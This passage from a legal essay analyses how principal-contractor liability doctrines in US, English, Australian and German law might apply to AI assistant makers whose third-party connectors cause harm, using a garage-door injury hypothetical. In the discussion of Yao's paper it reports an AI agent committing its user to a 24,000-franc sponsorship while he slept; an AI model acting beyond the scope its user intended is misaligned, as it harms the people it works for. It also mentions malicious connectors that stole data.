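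*Sandoval* shows how demanding this can be. Qualcomm shut down one circuit at its power plant so that a contractor could inspect it, and warned the contractor that the others were still live. After Qualcomm's employees left the room, the contractor had the cover taken off a live circuit, and Martin Sandoval, a specialist working for the contractor, suffered third-degree burns over a third of his body. A jury put 46 percent of the fault on Qualcomm. The California Supreme Court reversed the verdict because Qualcomm had not affirmatively contributed to the injury. The principal must have "induced — not just failed to prevent" the contractor's harmful conduct, according to the opinion as quoted by the law firm Horvitz & Levy.

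California developed that strict test for contractors' workers. The neighbour isn't one, so she could rely on the wording of section 414, which makes a principal liable for carelessly failing to use the control it retained, if it owed her a duty of care. In Iowa she would probably still lose, because *Van Fossen* requires control over the contractor's day-to-day operations.

An assistant maker can decide which tools the model sees, when the user has to confirm an action, and whether a connector stays available, but it does not control the code that moves the door. Every customer can drop a supplier, and if that alone counted as retained control, the general rule would protect hardly anyone.

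The neighbour's argument would be stronger if the maker had had the right to approve updates and had let this one through without testing it, or if it had ignored earlier complaints. As it was, the maker had only a day to act.

### Whether the supplier is a contractor at all

All these rules presuppose that somebody engaged the contractor. The Ninth Circuit's *4.14 Independent Contractor*, a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, requires more than freedom from control: the contractor must also perform services for the other person under an express or implied agreement. A tool supplier is free enough from control, but the agreement is harder to find, and it depends on how the connector reached the user:

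- **Built in by the maker:** There is normally a contract, and the supplier can plausibly be said to work for the maker.
- **Chosen from the maker's directory:** The supplier may have accepted the directory's terms, but a shop that lets others use its shelves has not necessarily hired them. The maker may pay the supplier nothing and give it no instructions.
- **Added by web address:** The maker and the supplier may never have heard of each other.
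- **Used by another firm's agent:** If the maker has a contract at all, it is with the firm behind the agent, which in turn may or may not have one with the connector's supplier.

The definition does not mention payment, so payment is not decisive. An unpaid supplier could be working under an implied agreement, for example if the assistant maker asked it to build a connector and both expected to gain customers. Simply publishing a tool that works with a common standard looks much less like an agreement to serve any particular maker.

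If the supplier were not a contractor, the rule that protects principals would no longer apply, but the neighbour would also lose most of its exceptions, which make principals liable for the contractors they engage. A maker that engaged nobody is ordinarily no more responsible for the supplier's carelessness than a stranger would be. The neighbour could still sue the maker for its own negligence, or argue that the assistant and the connector together are a defective product.

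In *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, Van Loo (2020) lists technology platforms that connect consumers to app developers alongside banks that use outside call centres and oil companies that use drilling contractors. He argues that reports of the demise of liability for other firms' conduct are incomplete. The grouping makes economic sense because in each case a large firm profits from a smaller firm's work. But an assistant maker usually doesn't instruct the supplier of a listed connector the way a bank instructs its call centre.

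The family may fit the role of principal better. They own the garage door and benefit from it, and if they picked the connector themselves, they also chose the supplier. That makes their position much like Rath's, while the assistant maker looks more like a firm that referred her to the mechanic. *Maloney* also lists a landowner's duty to keep property reasonably safe among an owner's non-delegable duties. The comparison is harsh on the family, who could not check the supplier's software, but Rath knew nothing about hydraulic hoses either.

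### What two papers on AI agents propose

Gabison and Xian start from agency law, which requires both the principal and the agent to agree to the relationship. They doubt that current AI agents can do so, and therefore look mainly to the people and firms around the agent. Someone who carelessly chooses an AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then chooses other agents for parts of the task, Gabison and Xian think the claim is more likely to be for negligent supervision. They also expect a platform's liability to depend on how much it controls the agents it hosts.

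One of their hypothetical cases resembles the garage door. A security company's AI agent detects a burglar at a factory and asks another firm's AI system to send a drone, which loses control and falls on a bystander's car. The bystander sues the factory's owner, the security company and the drone firm. Gabison and Xian don't say who should win, and they generally assume sufficient control, which would be the main point in dispute.

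They also suggest that courts could treat systems of several agents as a risky activity and apply strict liability if cascading failures or collusion between agents injure outsiders too often. The neighbour doesn't have evidence of that. The New York judges wrote that drivers haul oversized loads safely "countless times daily", and a maker could say the same about software that closes garage doors. The argument might be stronger for long chains of agents whose failures persist even when every firm takes care. The risk depends on the task the software performs, so a connector that operates a crane over a busy street could qualify as a risky activity more easily than one that reads a calendar.

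Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses the contractor rule more directly. When a user states a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, Yao compares the user to a principal and the agent to an independent contractor. The main example is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had not controlled how the agent did the task, so Yao would not automatically make him liable. Yao would instead hold liable the developer or deployer that gave the agent such wide powers, much as if it had equipped a contractor with dangerous tools.

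This comparison has a serious weakness. A victim who can't hold a homeowner liable for a careless roofer can still sue the roofer, but nobody can sue the AI agent that Yao puts in the roofer's place. Holding the developer liable may well be fair, but the contractor rule doesn't justify it. Yao has to rely on the law on negligence and defective design for that, and could probably have started with it. When an outside firm's connector causes the harm, the firm is a real contractor that the victim can sue, and the ordinary rule then protects the assistant maker. Yao mentions that a "tool provider" may also be liable, but doesn't explain how to divide the loss between it and the developer.

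Yao's practical proposals are more useful here. One is that an agent should describe any high-risk action and get the user's confirmation before taking it. That might have stopped the Davos sponsorship, but it would not have helped the neighbour, because the parent would have confirmed closing the garage door.

Another proposal would have developers keep tamper-proof logs of prompts, tool calls and approvals, and let courts draw conclusions against a developer whose logs are missing. In the garage case, a log would show that the model called the right tool with the right input. This would help the neighbour prove that the supplier was at fault and help the maker show that its own software was not. Yao acknowledges that the framework has not been tested against court decisions, and that strict liability, compulsory insurance or compensation funds would serve victims better when the liable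 party has no money.

### The neighbour's claim

The neighbour's broken wrist is clearly physical harm, which these sections of the Restatement cover, whereas the stolen 3,000 euros would be much harder to fit in. She can also show that the supplier was careless, because it sent out an update without testing it. It is harder for her to make the assistant maker answer for that carelessness.

The inherent danger exception is unlikely to help her. Closing a garage door by remote control is not very dangerous if the software works, and testing an update is an ordinary precaution. A California court might be more generous to her than one in New York or Iowa, since a heavy door that moves while nobody is watching is a recognisable danger. But even in California, the maker would argue that the failure to test was collateral negligence.

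Her best argument is *Maloney*, and it is strongest if the maker built the connector in, because the maker then chose the supplier, profits from the connector, and could have insisted on insurance. She would still need either a law requiring assistant makers to provide specified safeguards or a judge willing to treat a software-controlled door as equipment that threatens grave injury unless carefully maintained. Rath's duty rested on detailed legislation about brakes, and the court in *Maloney* treated that legislation as proof of the danger. Without similar legislation, I expect most courts would reject her argument.

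The argument is much weaker if the user picked the connector from the maker's directory, because the user made the final choice and the supplier may not be the maker's contractor. If the user typed in the connector's web address, the argument has almost no force. If another firm's agent used the connector, that firm is the more natural defendant, provided it chose the connector. In the first two cases, the neighbour might do better to sue the family, provided a court accepts that updating the connector is part of keeping the property safe.

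If a court extended *Maloney* to a built-in connector, the maker would owe the neighbour full compensation and could claim it back from a supplier with almost no money. Traynor's view was that a principal in that position had been free to choose a contractor who could pay.

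## A school and its hired swimming teachers: duties that cannot be handed over

The rule in *Maloney v. Rath* protected a stranger from a badly maintained machine. The separate duty towards people in the defendant's care does not help the neighbour with the broken wrist, but the family has a better chance of relying on it because they had a relationship with the assistant maker before the accident.

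The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. A class teacher had come along, but the swimming teacher and the lifeguard were not employees of the education authority. Beryl Stopford, who ran Direct Swimming Services, had supplied them under a contract with the authority. She appeared to be an independent contractor, so the authority was not vicariously liable for her, the swimming teacher or the lifeguard.

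The girl argued that the authority nevertheless owed her a duty it could not delegate. Two lower courts rejected that argument before trial, and all five Supreme Court judges restored it. They decided only whether such a duty could exist. The case then had to go back to the High Court to establish whether the swimming teacher or the lifeguard had been careless.

An ordinary duty of care would have required the authority only to act carefully itself, for instance in choosing Stopford. Under a non-delegable duty, it would also be liable if the swimming teacher or the lifeguard was careless, just as Rath was liable for her mechanic's carelessness.

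### The five conditions

Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, said the chief problem in this area was "to prevent the exception from eating up the rule". He put aside the older cases on dangerous work, some of which he thought rested on arbitrary distinctions, and set five conditions for the rest:

1. The claimant is a child or a patient, or is for some other reason especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection against injury. Prisoners and care home residents would probably qualify. The law has long protected such people from careless treatment by those with a great deal of control over their lives.
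2. An earlier relationship placed the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care, and a court can infer from it a positive duty to protect the claimant. Most people only have to avoid injuring others through their own carelessness, so a duty to answer for someone else's care needs a source other than the accident. A high level of risk is not enough, because ordinary negligence law already adjusts to that.
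3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant performs the duty personally, through employees or through outsiders. Parents must by law have their children educated, and they generally know nothing about a school's contractors. Only the school can check whether those contractors are competent.
4. The defendant has handed over an integral part of what it undertook to do, along with its control over the claimant. This limits the liability to tasks the defendant took on. A school that takes pupils to the zoo has not undertaken to run a zoo, so it does not answer for the zookeeper.
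5. The contractor was careless in performing that very task, and not in some collateral respect. A school that undertakes to supervise a swimming lesson answers for an inattentive lifeguard. It would presumably not answer if the lifeguard later reversed her car into a pupil's bicycle.

Much depends on whether the defendant undertook to provide a service or only to arrange it. Lord Sumption approved an earlier decision that an education authority was not liable for a taxi firm's carelessness, because its duty was only to arrange and pay for the children's transport. He also approved a decision in favour of the Ministry of Defence, which had arranged for German hospitals to treat soldiers' families but had not undertaken to treat them itself.

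Lady Hale, who agreed with him, imagined three girls injured in identical swimming lessons. Amelia's parents pay school fees, so she can rely on a contract. Belinda's school employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them. Clara's school charges no fees and hires a contractor, so without a non-delegable duty she could not claim against the school. Lady Hale thought an ordinary member of the public would find this difference baffling.

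She also answered an objection from the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote in 1956 that contractors were often far richer than the people who hired them. She said that large organisations now outsource work to "much poorer and un- or under-insured contractors". The connector's supplier fits that description well. A contractor's poverty is a reason for having the duty, but it is not one of the five conditions, so a victim still has to show that the duty exists.

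### A bank's doctor and a dental practice

English courts had also been widening vicarious liability to cover some relationships that resembled employment. *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020) limited that expansion. According to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020), Barclays required job applicants to pass a medical examination and sent them to Gordon Bates, a self-employed doctor, who examined them at his home without a chaperone. Bates died in 2009, and 126 claimants sued the bank, alleging that he had sexually assaulted them between 1968 and about 1984.

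They won in two courts, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. The judges asked whether Bates was in business on his own account or in a relationship "akin to employment" with Barclays. The bank had booked the appointments and written the questions he had to answer, but it paid him a fee for each report, and he could refuse any examination. The court compared him to a window cleaner or an auditor. A software firm that supplies a connector to many customers is at least as independent as Bates was, so in England the family could hardly hold the assistant's maker vicariously liable for the firm.

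A claim for breach of a non-delegable duty can succeed where vicarious liability fails, as the Court of Appeal's *Iris Hughes v Rajendra Rattan* (2022) shows. Rattan owned a dental practice in Kent. He never treated Hughes himself, but she alleged that four of the dentists who did had been negligent. Rattan employed one of them, a trainee, and accepted vicarious liability for any negligence by that dentist. The other three were self-employed, had complete clinical freedom, chose their own hours and could work elsewhere.

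Because of that independence, the judges held "with some hesitation" that Rattan was not vicariously liable for the three dentists. They did not hesitate to hold that he owed Hughes a non-delegable duty. He had contracted with the National Health Service to provide the treatment, and he was the only dentist named on the treatment plan she signed. The self-employed dentists had also agreed not to treat the practice's patients within a two-mile radius for two years after leaving. Rattan argued that he had merely arranged her treatment. Her lawyer replied that this would make the practice little more than a booking agency whenever one of the three treated a patient.

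The Court of Appeal also refused to read the conditions narrowly. Hughes did not have to be more vulnerable than other patients, and it did not matter that she was an adult who could have gone to another practice. She could state a preference for a particular dentist, but that did not give her control over how Rattan met his obligations.

The ruling settled only who would have to pay if the dentists had been negligent. No court had yet decided whether they had been. Rattan was better protected than most assistant makers would be, because the three dentists had promised to reimburse him and had to carry professional liability cover. The supplier in the garage case could not reimburse anyone.

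### When the contractor does it on purpose

A supplier who steals acts intentionally, which is not carelessness in the everyday sense. That distinction mattered in Australia for two decades after four of the seven judges in *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003) held that a non-delegable duty could not cover intentional crimes.

The High Court of Australia overturned that part of *Lepore* in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026). The claimant, known as AA, was 13 when the parish priest Ronald Pickin sexually assaulted him in 1969. Pickin had taught scripture at AA's school and invited boys to his house on Friday nights. AA had to accept that the diocese was not vicariously liable, because in 2024 the same court had confined that form of liability to employers. He won on the non-delegable duty instead, and the diocese had to pay him 335,960 Australian dollars.

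Three of the judges explained in joint reasons that negligence is conduct below a certain standard, not a state of mind, so a person who deliberately injures someone in his charge has also failed to take reasonable care. Some judges in *Lepore* had feared that such a duty would make schools insurers against every harm. The three judges replied that the harm must have been reasonably foreseeable, and that a duty-holder can usually reduce a foreseeable risk, for example by making unannounced inspections. But the victim does not have to prove that the duty-holder neglected any such precaution.

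Two of the seven judges would have dismissed AA's appeal. The law firm Lander & Rogers, in *Non-delegable duty expanded*, calls the result a "quasi-strict" standard and thinks the foreseeability requirement will rarely protect defendants, since AA did not have to show that the diocese should have suspected Pickin himself. If a court took the same approach to malicious tools, having no reason to suspect a particular supplier would not help an assistant maker, because after the attacks of 2025 and 2026 any maker could foresee that some suppliers would steal.

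The duty can also cover property. Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026) quotes Justice Edelman, who wrote separately that the duty extends to deliberate damage to another's "goods or land". In the 1960s English case *Morris v C.W. Martin & Sons*, a cleaning firm was held liable when an employee stole a customer's fur. Lord Sumption cites Lord Denning's analysis, which relied on the firm's duty to see that proper care was taken of the goods. Camera recordings and card details are neither goods nor land, so the family would need a court to extend the duty further.

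More basically, the thief must be the defendant's delegate. The High Court of Australia defines a delegate as someone who performs, for the duty-holder, a function to which the duty relates. Neither the publisher of postmark-mcp nor the strangers who uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub were performing a function for an assistant maker. The Australian ruling would matter more if a supplier hired by the maker to store customers' data began to sell it. Even then, the customers would first have to show that the maker owed them a non-delegable duty.

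### Germany: contract or no contract

In German law, liability depends much more on whether the victim had a contract with the defendant. Under section 278 of the Civil Code, a party to a contract is liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform that contract as if the fault were its own. This includes independent contractors, and the party is liable even if it chose them carefully.

A victim without a contract has to use section 831. It makes a principal liable for harm that a helper unlawfully causes while carrying out a task, but the principal avoids liability by proving that it selected and supervised the helper with proper care, or that the harm would have happened even with that care. Section 831 generally covers only helpers who must follow the principal's instructions, which excludes most independent firms.

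The difference has tempted German courts to broaden the idea of a contract. In a 1911 case before the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, a shopper had asked to see some linoleum, and an employee let two heavy rolls fall on her and her child. She had not yet agreed to buy any. The court held that the negotiations had already created duties similar to those under a contract, so the shop could not avoid liability by showing that it had chosen its employee carefully.

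Section 278 has a limit similar to the English line between providing and arranging. German courts do not normally treat a manufacturer as someone a shop uses to perform its contract, because the shop promised to deliver the goods, not make them. An assistant maker could make the same argument about a connector's supplier, but a manufacturer has usually finished its work by the time of the sale, whereas the supplier keeps running the service on its own servers. If the assistant maker promised a service that controls the house, the supplier helps perform that promise each time the service operates the door.

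### The assistant user and the five conditions

The user's strongest argument is their lack of control. The model selects which tool to call, often without the user knowing who made it, and the user cannot see the code on the supplier's server. The assistant's maker could reply that the user chose the assistant and can cancel, but the Court of Appeal rejected that kind of argument in *Hughes*. Permission settings add little control, because a user who approves an action still has no say over how the supplier carries it out. The argument is weaker if the user picked the connector, because that user chose who would do the work, which Hughes could not do.

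The family would find it harder to show special vulnerability. It depends on software it cannot inspect and has given the assistant power over its home, but people depend in much the same way on their banks and phone makers, and an exception that covered them all would start to displace the rule. *Hughes* is little help here, since patients are already on Lord Sumption's list. A disabled person who needs an assistant to unlock the front door and order medicine has a better case, because they depend on it far more, and a court might find that important if the maker had advertised the assistant for that purpose.

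The most serious obstacle is custody. Lord Sumption wrote that the essential element is control over the claimant, and he disagreed with an earlier suggestion that control over the surroundings was required. An assistant may control the garage door and the payment card, but it does not have charge of the parents as a school has charge of its pupils. The Australian formula is wider because it includes the care or control of another's property. Lord Sumption called the Australian judges "broadly correct" about what makes a duty non-delegable, so an English court could borrow from them, but it would still have to accept that having access to an account or a door amounts to taking responsibility for it.

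The user also has to show that the maker took on a positive duty to protect them. Agreeing to close a door on request is a smaller undertaking than agreeing to keep a household safe. The maker of a product sold as a home security assistant would come closer to taking on that duty than the maker of a general assistant that can work with home-control software.

An English court would probably not find this duty towards an ordinary adult user. The family may not need it, because they are in Amelia's position, not Clara's. They have a contract with the maker, and as Lord Sumption noted, a firm that contracts to do work is normally taken to promise that whoever does it will be careful. The dispute would then be about what the maker promised and which exclusions in its terms are valid.

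### The garage door

In Germany the neighbour has no contract with the maker, and the supplier is probably too independent for section 831. She would have to prove that the maker itself was at fault.

If the maker built the connector in, the family can satisfy several of the English conditions. They did not choose the supplier, the maker gave the supplier an integral part of the service, and the supplier was careless in the very tasks it was given, which included storing the recordings and card details. The conditions on custody and vulnerability would still be hard to meet. The stolen 3,000 euros are also a problem, because Lord Sumption's conditions refer to protection against injury, though he also said that a defendant can assume responsibility for economic loss as well as physical harm.

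Section 278 would help the family much more in that situation. If home control was part of what the maker sold, the supplier's failure to test the update counts as the maker's own fault. German contract law also compensates pure economic loss, so the family could claim the 3,000 euros. The maker would argue that the thieves caused that loss, but protecting card details is meant to prevent this kind of theft. For the recordings, the family could normally recover the cost of restoring them but not their sentimental value. Standard terms in a German consumer contract cannot exclude liability for a helper's gross negligence, and releasing home-control software without any test might be grossly negligent.

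When a user picks a connector from the maker's directory, the maker can argue more strongly than Rattan, who said he only arranged the treatment, that it only arranged the service. If the listing shows the supplier's name and the user accepts the supplier's own terms, the maker looks more like an agency that puts the two in touch. The argument weakens if the maker presents the connector as part of its own service, takes the payment and has the assistant recommend it during a conversation. A German court would similarly have to decide whether the maker had promised home control or only access to a directory.

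A family that typed in the connector's web address has almost no claim of this kind in either country, because the maker did not engage the supplier or give it any task. The family is like parents who hire their own swimming teacher for the weekend, and the school is not responsible for that lesson.

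## A freight broker and the haulier it chose: liability for careless selection

The neighbour with the broken wrist may also have a claim based on the assistant maker's own conduct. She can argue that a careful firm would not have offered this supplier's connector. American lawyers call this *negligent selection* or negligent hiring. People injured in truck crashes often bring such claims against freight brokers, who find hauliers for companies with goods to ship. A broker resembles a directory of connectors because it owns no trucks and puts customers in touch with thousands of independent firms.

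### What the victim has to prove

Section 411 of the Restatement makes a principal liable for physical harm to outsiders if it failed to take reasonable care to employ "a competent and careful contractor". The rule covers only work that risks physical harm unless done skilfully and carefully, or work that fulfils a duty the principal owes to outsiders. Most American states recognise the claim, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

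Minnesota joined them in a case about sugar beets. Menholt Farms hired a local farm, Braaten Farms, to help haul its harvest around the clock. Braaten Farms gave one of the 12-hour shifts to Alberto Lopez without checking his driving record. Lopez had a suspended licence and several convictions for driving while impaired. Near the end of an all-night shift he crossed the centre line and seriously injured Pedro Alonzo, who was driving another beet truck. Menholt Farms had never asked how Braaten Farms screened its drivers.

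In *Alonzo v. Menholt*, Justice Chutich (2024) wrote for the Minnesota Supreme Court that negligent selection does not conflict with the rule protecting principals, because the principal is liable for its own negligence. But the judges split evenly on whether a jury could find Menholt Farms careless, so the lower court's ruling in the farm's favour stood.

Besides the injury, the victim has to prove that:

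1. the contractor was unfit for the job,
2. the principal knew this or should have known it, and
3. the harm resulted from that unfitness.

How thoroughly a principal must investigate a contractor depends on how dangerous the work is and how much skill it requires. Chutich explains that for simple work with little danger, a principal can assume that a contractor of good reputation is competent, but for highly dangerous work that takes special skill, the principal may have to go to "considerable pains" to investigate. She expects this heavier duty to fall more often on professional firms, which are better able to understand the work.

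In *Sievers v. McClure* (1987), Justice Matthews rejected a claim against an Alaskan builder whose roofing contractor had sent a helper onto an icy roof without the safety equipment that state law required. The helper fell to his death. The roofer was licensed, had 14 years of experience without a serious accident, and had done eight earlier jobs for the builder without complaint. The builder could rely on that record and did not have to examine the roofer's safety practices, which most people who hire contractors lack the knowledge to judge.

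In *Jones v. C.H. Robinson Worldwide, Inc.*, Judge Conrad describes a Virginia case with the opposite result. The tobacco company Philip Morris hired a contractor to dispose of the unknown contents of buried cylinders. Philip Morris's employee relied on what the contractor told him and on a brochure, and never found out whether the contractor's device for opening cylinders had worked before. A highly toxic chemical escaped, killing the contractor and injuring the plaintiffs. The Virginia Supreme Court held that reading a "self-serving brochure" was not reasonable care. A supplier's own description of its connector is not much better evidence than that brochure.

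The third requirement is narrow. If a principal carelessly hires a contractor who is usually attentive but has bad equipment, the principal is liable for an accident caused by the equipment, but not for one caused by the contractor's momentary inattention.

### Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II

Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off course and hit his tractor-trailer, which was stopped at the side of an Illinois road. The truck's driver, Yosniel Varela-Mojena, drove for the haulier Caribe Transport II, and the broker C.H. Robinson had arranged the shipment.

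Montgomery alleged that federal regulators had given Caribe Transport a "conditional" safety rating, the middle of three grades, for hauliers that lack adequate safety controls. The regulators had reportedly found problems with its drivers' qualifications and hours, its maintenance and its crash rate. He argued that C.H. Robinson therefore knew, or should have known, that hiring Caribe Transport was likely to lead to crashes.

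The lower courts never considered whether the broker had been careless, because they held that a 1994 federal law barred the claim. That law stops states from enforcing rules "related to a price, route, or service" of hauliers and brokers, with an exception for the states' authority to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles". The trial court and the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, followed an earlier Seventh Circuit decision that the exception did not cover claims like Montgomery's. In that earlier case, the court had required a direct link between the state's rule and motor vehicle safety and found none where the defendant was a broker, but other appeals courts disagreed.

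The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Montgomery in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). Justice Barrett wrote that "with respect to" means "concerns", and that a duty to choose hauliers carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods. C.H. Robinson, the broker, pointed out that a neighbouring provision, on transport within a single state, has no safety exception, so brokers would oddly be better protected there. Barrett conceded that the reason for this difference was not obvious, but said it was better to leave it unexplained than to rewrite the statute.

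The decision concerned *pre-emption*, the displacement of state law by federal law. It let Montgomery's claim proceed and sent the case back to the lower courts, without deciding whether C.H. Robinson had been careless. The 1994 law covers transport, so it does not affect the liability of assistant makers.

Justice Kavanaugh discussed the care a broker owes in more detail in a separate opinion, which Justice Alito joined. He accepted that brokers are often in a poor position to compare the safety of different hauliers. He expected a broker that acted reasonably and used reputable hauliers to win in court, and thought the need to prove causation would limit claims further. He acknowledged that lawsuits and insurance could be expensive even for brokers that win.

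### Which records a broker has to check, and how often

In *Schramm v. Foster*, Judge Motz (2004) dealt with another C.H. Robinson shipment, a load of soy milk bound for New Jersey. The driver had been driving for longer than the law allows. At the end of an exit ramp in Maryland, he drove into the path of a pick-up truck, which went under his trailer. The pick-up's young driver, Tyler Schramm, suffered severe and probably permanent brain damage.

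C.H. Robinson's contract required the haulier, Groff Brothers, to have a "Satisfactory" rating. Groff Brothers had no rating because it was a new company, and the broker knew it had none. Its public driver safety score was 74 in September 2001, and regulators considered a score of 75 or more deficient. The score had improved to 70.63 about six weeks before the accident.

Motz held that C.H. Robinson was not vicariously liable, because it did not control the driving, but let the claim for negligent hiring go to a jury. According to the ruling, as Conrad quotes it, reasonable care required the broker at least to check the safety statistics and evaluations in the government's public database, and to keep its own records to make sure that hauliers were not manipulating their business practices to avoid bad ratings. Groff Brothers' breach of contract and its marginal score both warranted further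 inquiry.

In *Jones* there were more warning signs. In September 2004 a truck belonging to AKJ Enterprises crossed the median of a Virginia motorway and hit Winford Jones's truck head-on. C.H. Robinson had checked that AKJ had insurance and a federal operating licence, and knew that its rating was conditional, but had looked no further. Jones's evidence went well beyond that:

- The conditional rating put AKJ in breach of its contract with C.H. Robinson, which again required "Satisfactory".
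- AKJ's public scores for drivers and vehicles were among the worst 3% in the country.
- Its insurance had been cancelled eight times between 2001 and 2004.
- C.H. Robinson's own computer system listed breakdowns, vehicles taken out of service for violations, and two earlier crashes.
- The same owners had run a previous haulier that also worked for C.H. Robinson, and Jones could use its road safety record too.

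Conrad held that C.H. Robinson had a duty to investigate AKJ, but left it to the jury to decide what a reasonable investigation would have involved. The government's database carried a warning that the scores might not suit purposes other than enforcement, and the experts disagreed about its significance. It was also unclear whether AKJ's entries in the broker's system were worse than those of other hauliers. Conrad did not find the evidence of causation particularly strong, but the driver had held her commercial licence for only two months, and AKJ's conditional rating was partly due to how it hired drivers.

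The federal court in *Gilley v. CH Robinson Worldwide, Inc* (2021) held that a broker can be liable for negligent selection even if it broke no law or industry standard.

How often a broker has to check a haulier was an issue in a Dallas case in which a jury, in July 2026, set damages at $604 million for a crash that killed three people in stopped traffic. The haulier, Lupus Superior, had a "Satisfactory" rating and had delivered nearly 270 loads for C.H. Robinson's customers. According to FleetOwner's *C.H. Robinson loses in $604 million nuclear verdict*, one of the plaintiffs' main arguments was that the broker had looked at the rating but not monitored the regulator's more detailed safety scores. Their expert, who had also been Jones's expert, said that Lupus Superior had exceeded the thresholds for unsafe driving and driving hours in every month of the preceding year.

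The brokers' trade association replied that the jury had seen data that brokers cannot access (Lockridge 2026, *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling*). If that is right, it is hard to see how C.H. Robinson should have known about those scores.

The verdict is weak evidence of what careful selection requires. According to the Armchair Attorney Podcast, the jury put 45% of the responsibility on the driver, 32% on Lupus Superior and 23% on C.H. Robinson, but it also found that the driver was C.H. Robinson's "borrowed employee". Art of Procurement, a trade website, says that finding exposed the broker to liability, and the finding concerns control over the driver, not how the broker chose the haulier. C.H. Robinson denies negligence and is appealing.

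Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes brokers as walking a tightrope between overseeing hauliers properly and controlling their operations. Assistant makers could face the same difficulty, because a maker that told a supplier how to write its code would look more like an employer. But neither Motz nor Conrad treated delivery instructions and required calls from the road as control. By that standard, a maker could test connectors and question suppliers quite thoroughly without becoming vicariously liable for what the suppliers do.

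### What an assistant maker could look up

Most of the records in the trucking cases have a rough counterpart for connectors:

| Subject | Where to look | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | company registers, the publisher's other accounts, the firm whose service the connector uses | that firm has never heard of the publisher, or the same people ran a tool that a store removed |
| Security history | public databases of vulnerabilities, incident reports, the supplier's release notes | repeated serious flaws, or slow repairs |
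| Permissions | the data and actions the connector asks for | access that the task doesn't require |
| Changes since review | new tests of the live connector, compared with the results at review | a new owner, different behaviour, or updates without notice |
| The maker's own files | users' complaints, logs of failed tool calls | several reports of the same fault |

Identity is the easiest of these to check, but it reveals little about carelessness. Lockridge quotes Rob Carpenter, a trucking safety consultant, who says identity checks help against fraud but do "not answer the safety question". They may not even stop fraud. The publisher of postmark-mcp used his real name, so only asking Postmark would have exposed him. The supplier in the garage case is a real firm with a real product, and would pass any identity check.

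Reviewing the connector's permissions would have been more useful there. It stored payment card details, which it did not need to close a garage door, and a reviewer could have asked why. The maker could also have asked how the supplier tested its updates and whether it had insurance. But a lack of insurance may not make a supplier unfit. Matthews cites an earlier Alaskan decision that a contractor was not incompetent merely because he had no insurance for his workers.

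A broker chooses a haulier again for every load, whereas a directory may list a connector once and leave it there for years while the supplier keeps changing it. The Restatement's principle that care should be proportionate to danger suggests retesting a connector that controls doors or moves money after every announced update, and at random times in between. A connector that looks up train times needs much less testing.

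### Why the lack of an official rating matters

Federal regulators inspect hauliers, collect data on their crashes and violations, and publish a rating, but no public authority does this for connectors. Montgomery could base his claim on the haulier's one-word public rating, whereas the neighbour would have to obtain the maker's internal files through litigation and pay an expert to explain what a careful maker would have noticed.

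The maker has a problem too, because it can't point to an official "Satisfactory" rating. The Dallas verdict suggests that a good rating may not persuade a jury anyway, but it is still better evidence than a firm's own opinion of its supplier. Security scans are a poor substitute because different stores' scanners disagree widely. A maker that ignored a scanner's warning could argue, as C.H. Robinson could about its computer records, that the warning did not distinguish this supplier from the others.

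Hauliers also have to carry liability insurance (at least $750,000 at the time of *Schramm*), while tool suppliers have no such general obligation. Jones received $756,231 in a settlement over AKJ's liability before the court ruled on his claim against the broker.

Without outside ratings, the maker's own files are the most important evidence of what it knew, and user complaints are the part a jury can most easily understand.

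### The garage door with a clean record

Suppose the family picked the connector from the maker's reviewed directory. The supplier had been listed there for two years, had fixed reported flaws promptly, and had never drawn a complaint.

The maker would first argue that section 411 does not apply because, unlike a broker, it did not pick the supplier for this job. The neighbour could cite the Oklahoma Supreme Court, which placed the duty on businesses for which selecting hauliers is "an integral part of the business". She could also cite *Schramm*, where the duty rested partly on C.H. Robinson having actively inserted itself between the shipper and the haulier. Her argument is stronger if the assistant suggested the connector during a conversation than if the family found it in a list.

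Even if a court accepted that, she would probably lose. The supplier's record is about as good as the Alaskan roofer's, and the maker could rely on it. She might fairly answer that a software company, unlike a builder hiring a roofer, is well able to judge how another software company tests its updates, which fits Chutich's remark about professional firms. But if the supplier normally tested its updates, a closer look would have found nothing alarming. The accident would then have resulted from a single lapse, not from a failing that made it careless to choose the supplier.

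### The garage door after two complaints

Now suppose that, in the month before the accident, two users had told the maker that the connector had opened their garage doors when they asked it to close them, each time just after an update. Nobody replied, and the connector stayed in the directory.

Because the maker had been told about the problem, the neighbour no longer has to argue about what it should have discovered. The maker would respond that two complaints are very few for a connector with, say, 40,000 users, and that all popular connectors attract some. That argument might succeed if the complaints were about slow responses. But a heavy door that opens by itself can injure someone, and the maker could have tested the connector or written to the supplier with little effort. A jury could easily find that doing nothing was unreasonable.

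A claim for careless selection faces a technical difficulty because the complaints arrived after the maker had listed the connector. The maker's mistake was therefore keeping the supplier, not choosing it. Conrad treats *negligent retention* as a separate claim, and Jones could not use it because he had not properly pleaded it. The neighbour should therefore plead both negligent selection and negligent retention. She could also argue that the maker chose the supplier again every time it offered the connector to someone new.

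The neighbour still has to connect the complaints to her injury. In a Virginia case that Conrad discusses, an employer hired a man with drunk-driving convictions, who then stole a truck and caused an accident while using it for his own purposes outside working hours. The convictions did not make that foreseeable. Complaints about the connector's billing would not help the neighbour for the same reason, but these complaints described the fault that injured her. She would also have to show that a reasonable response to them would have prevented the accident, for instance because the maker would have suspended the connector once it learned that the supplier was releasing untested updates.

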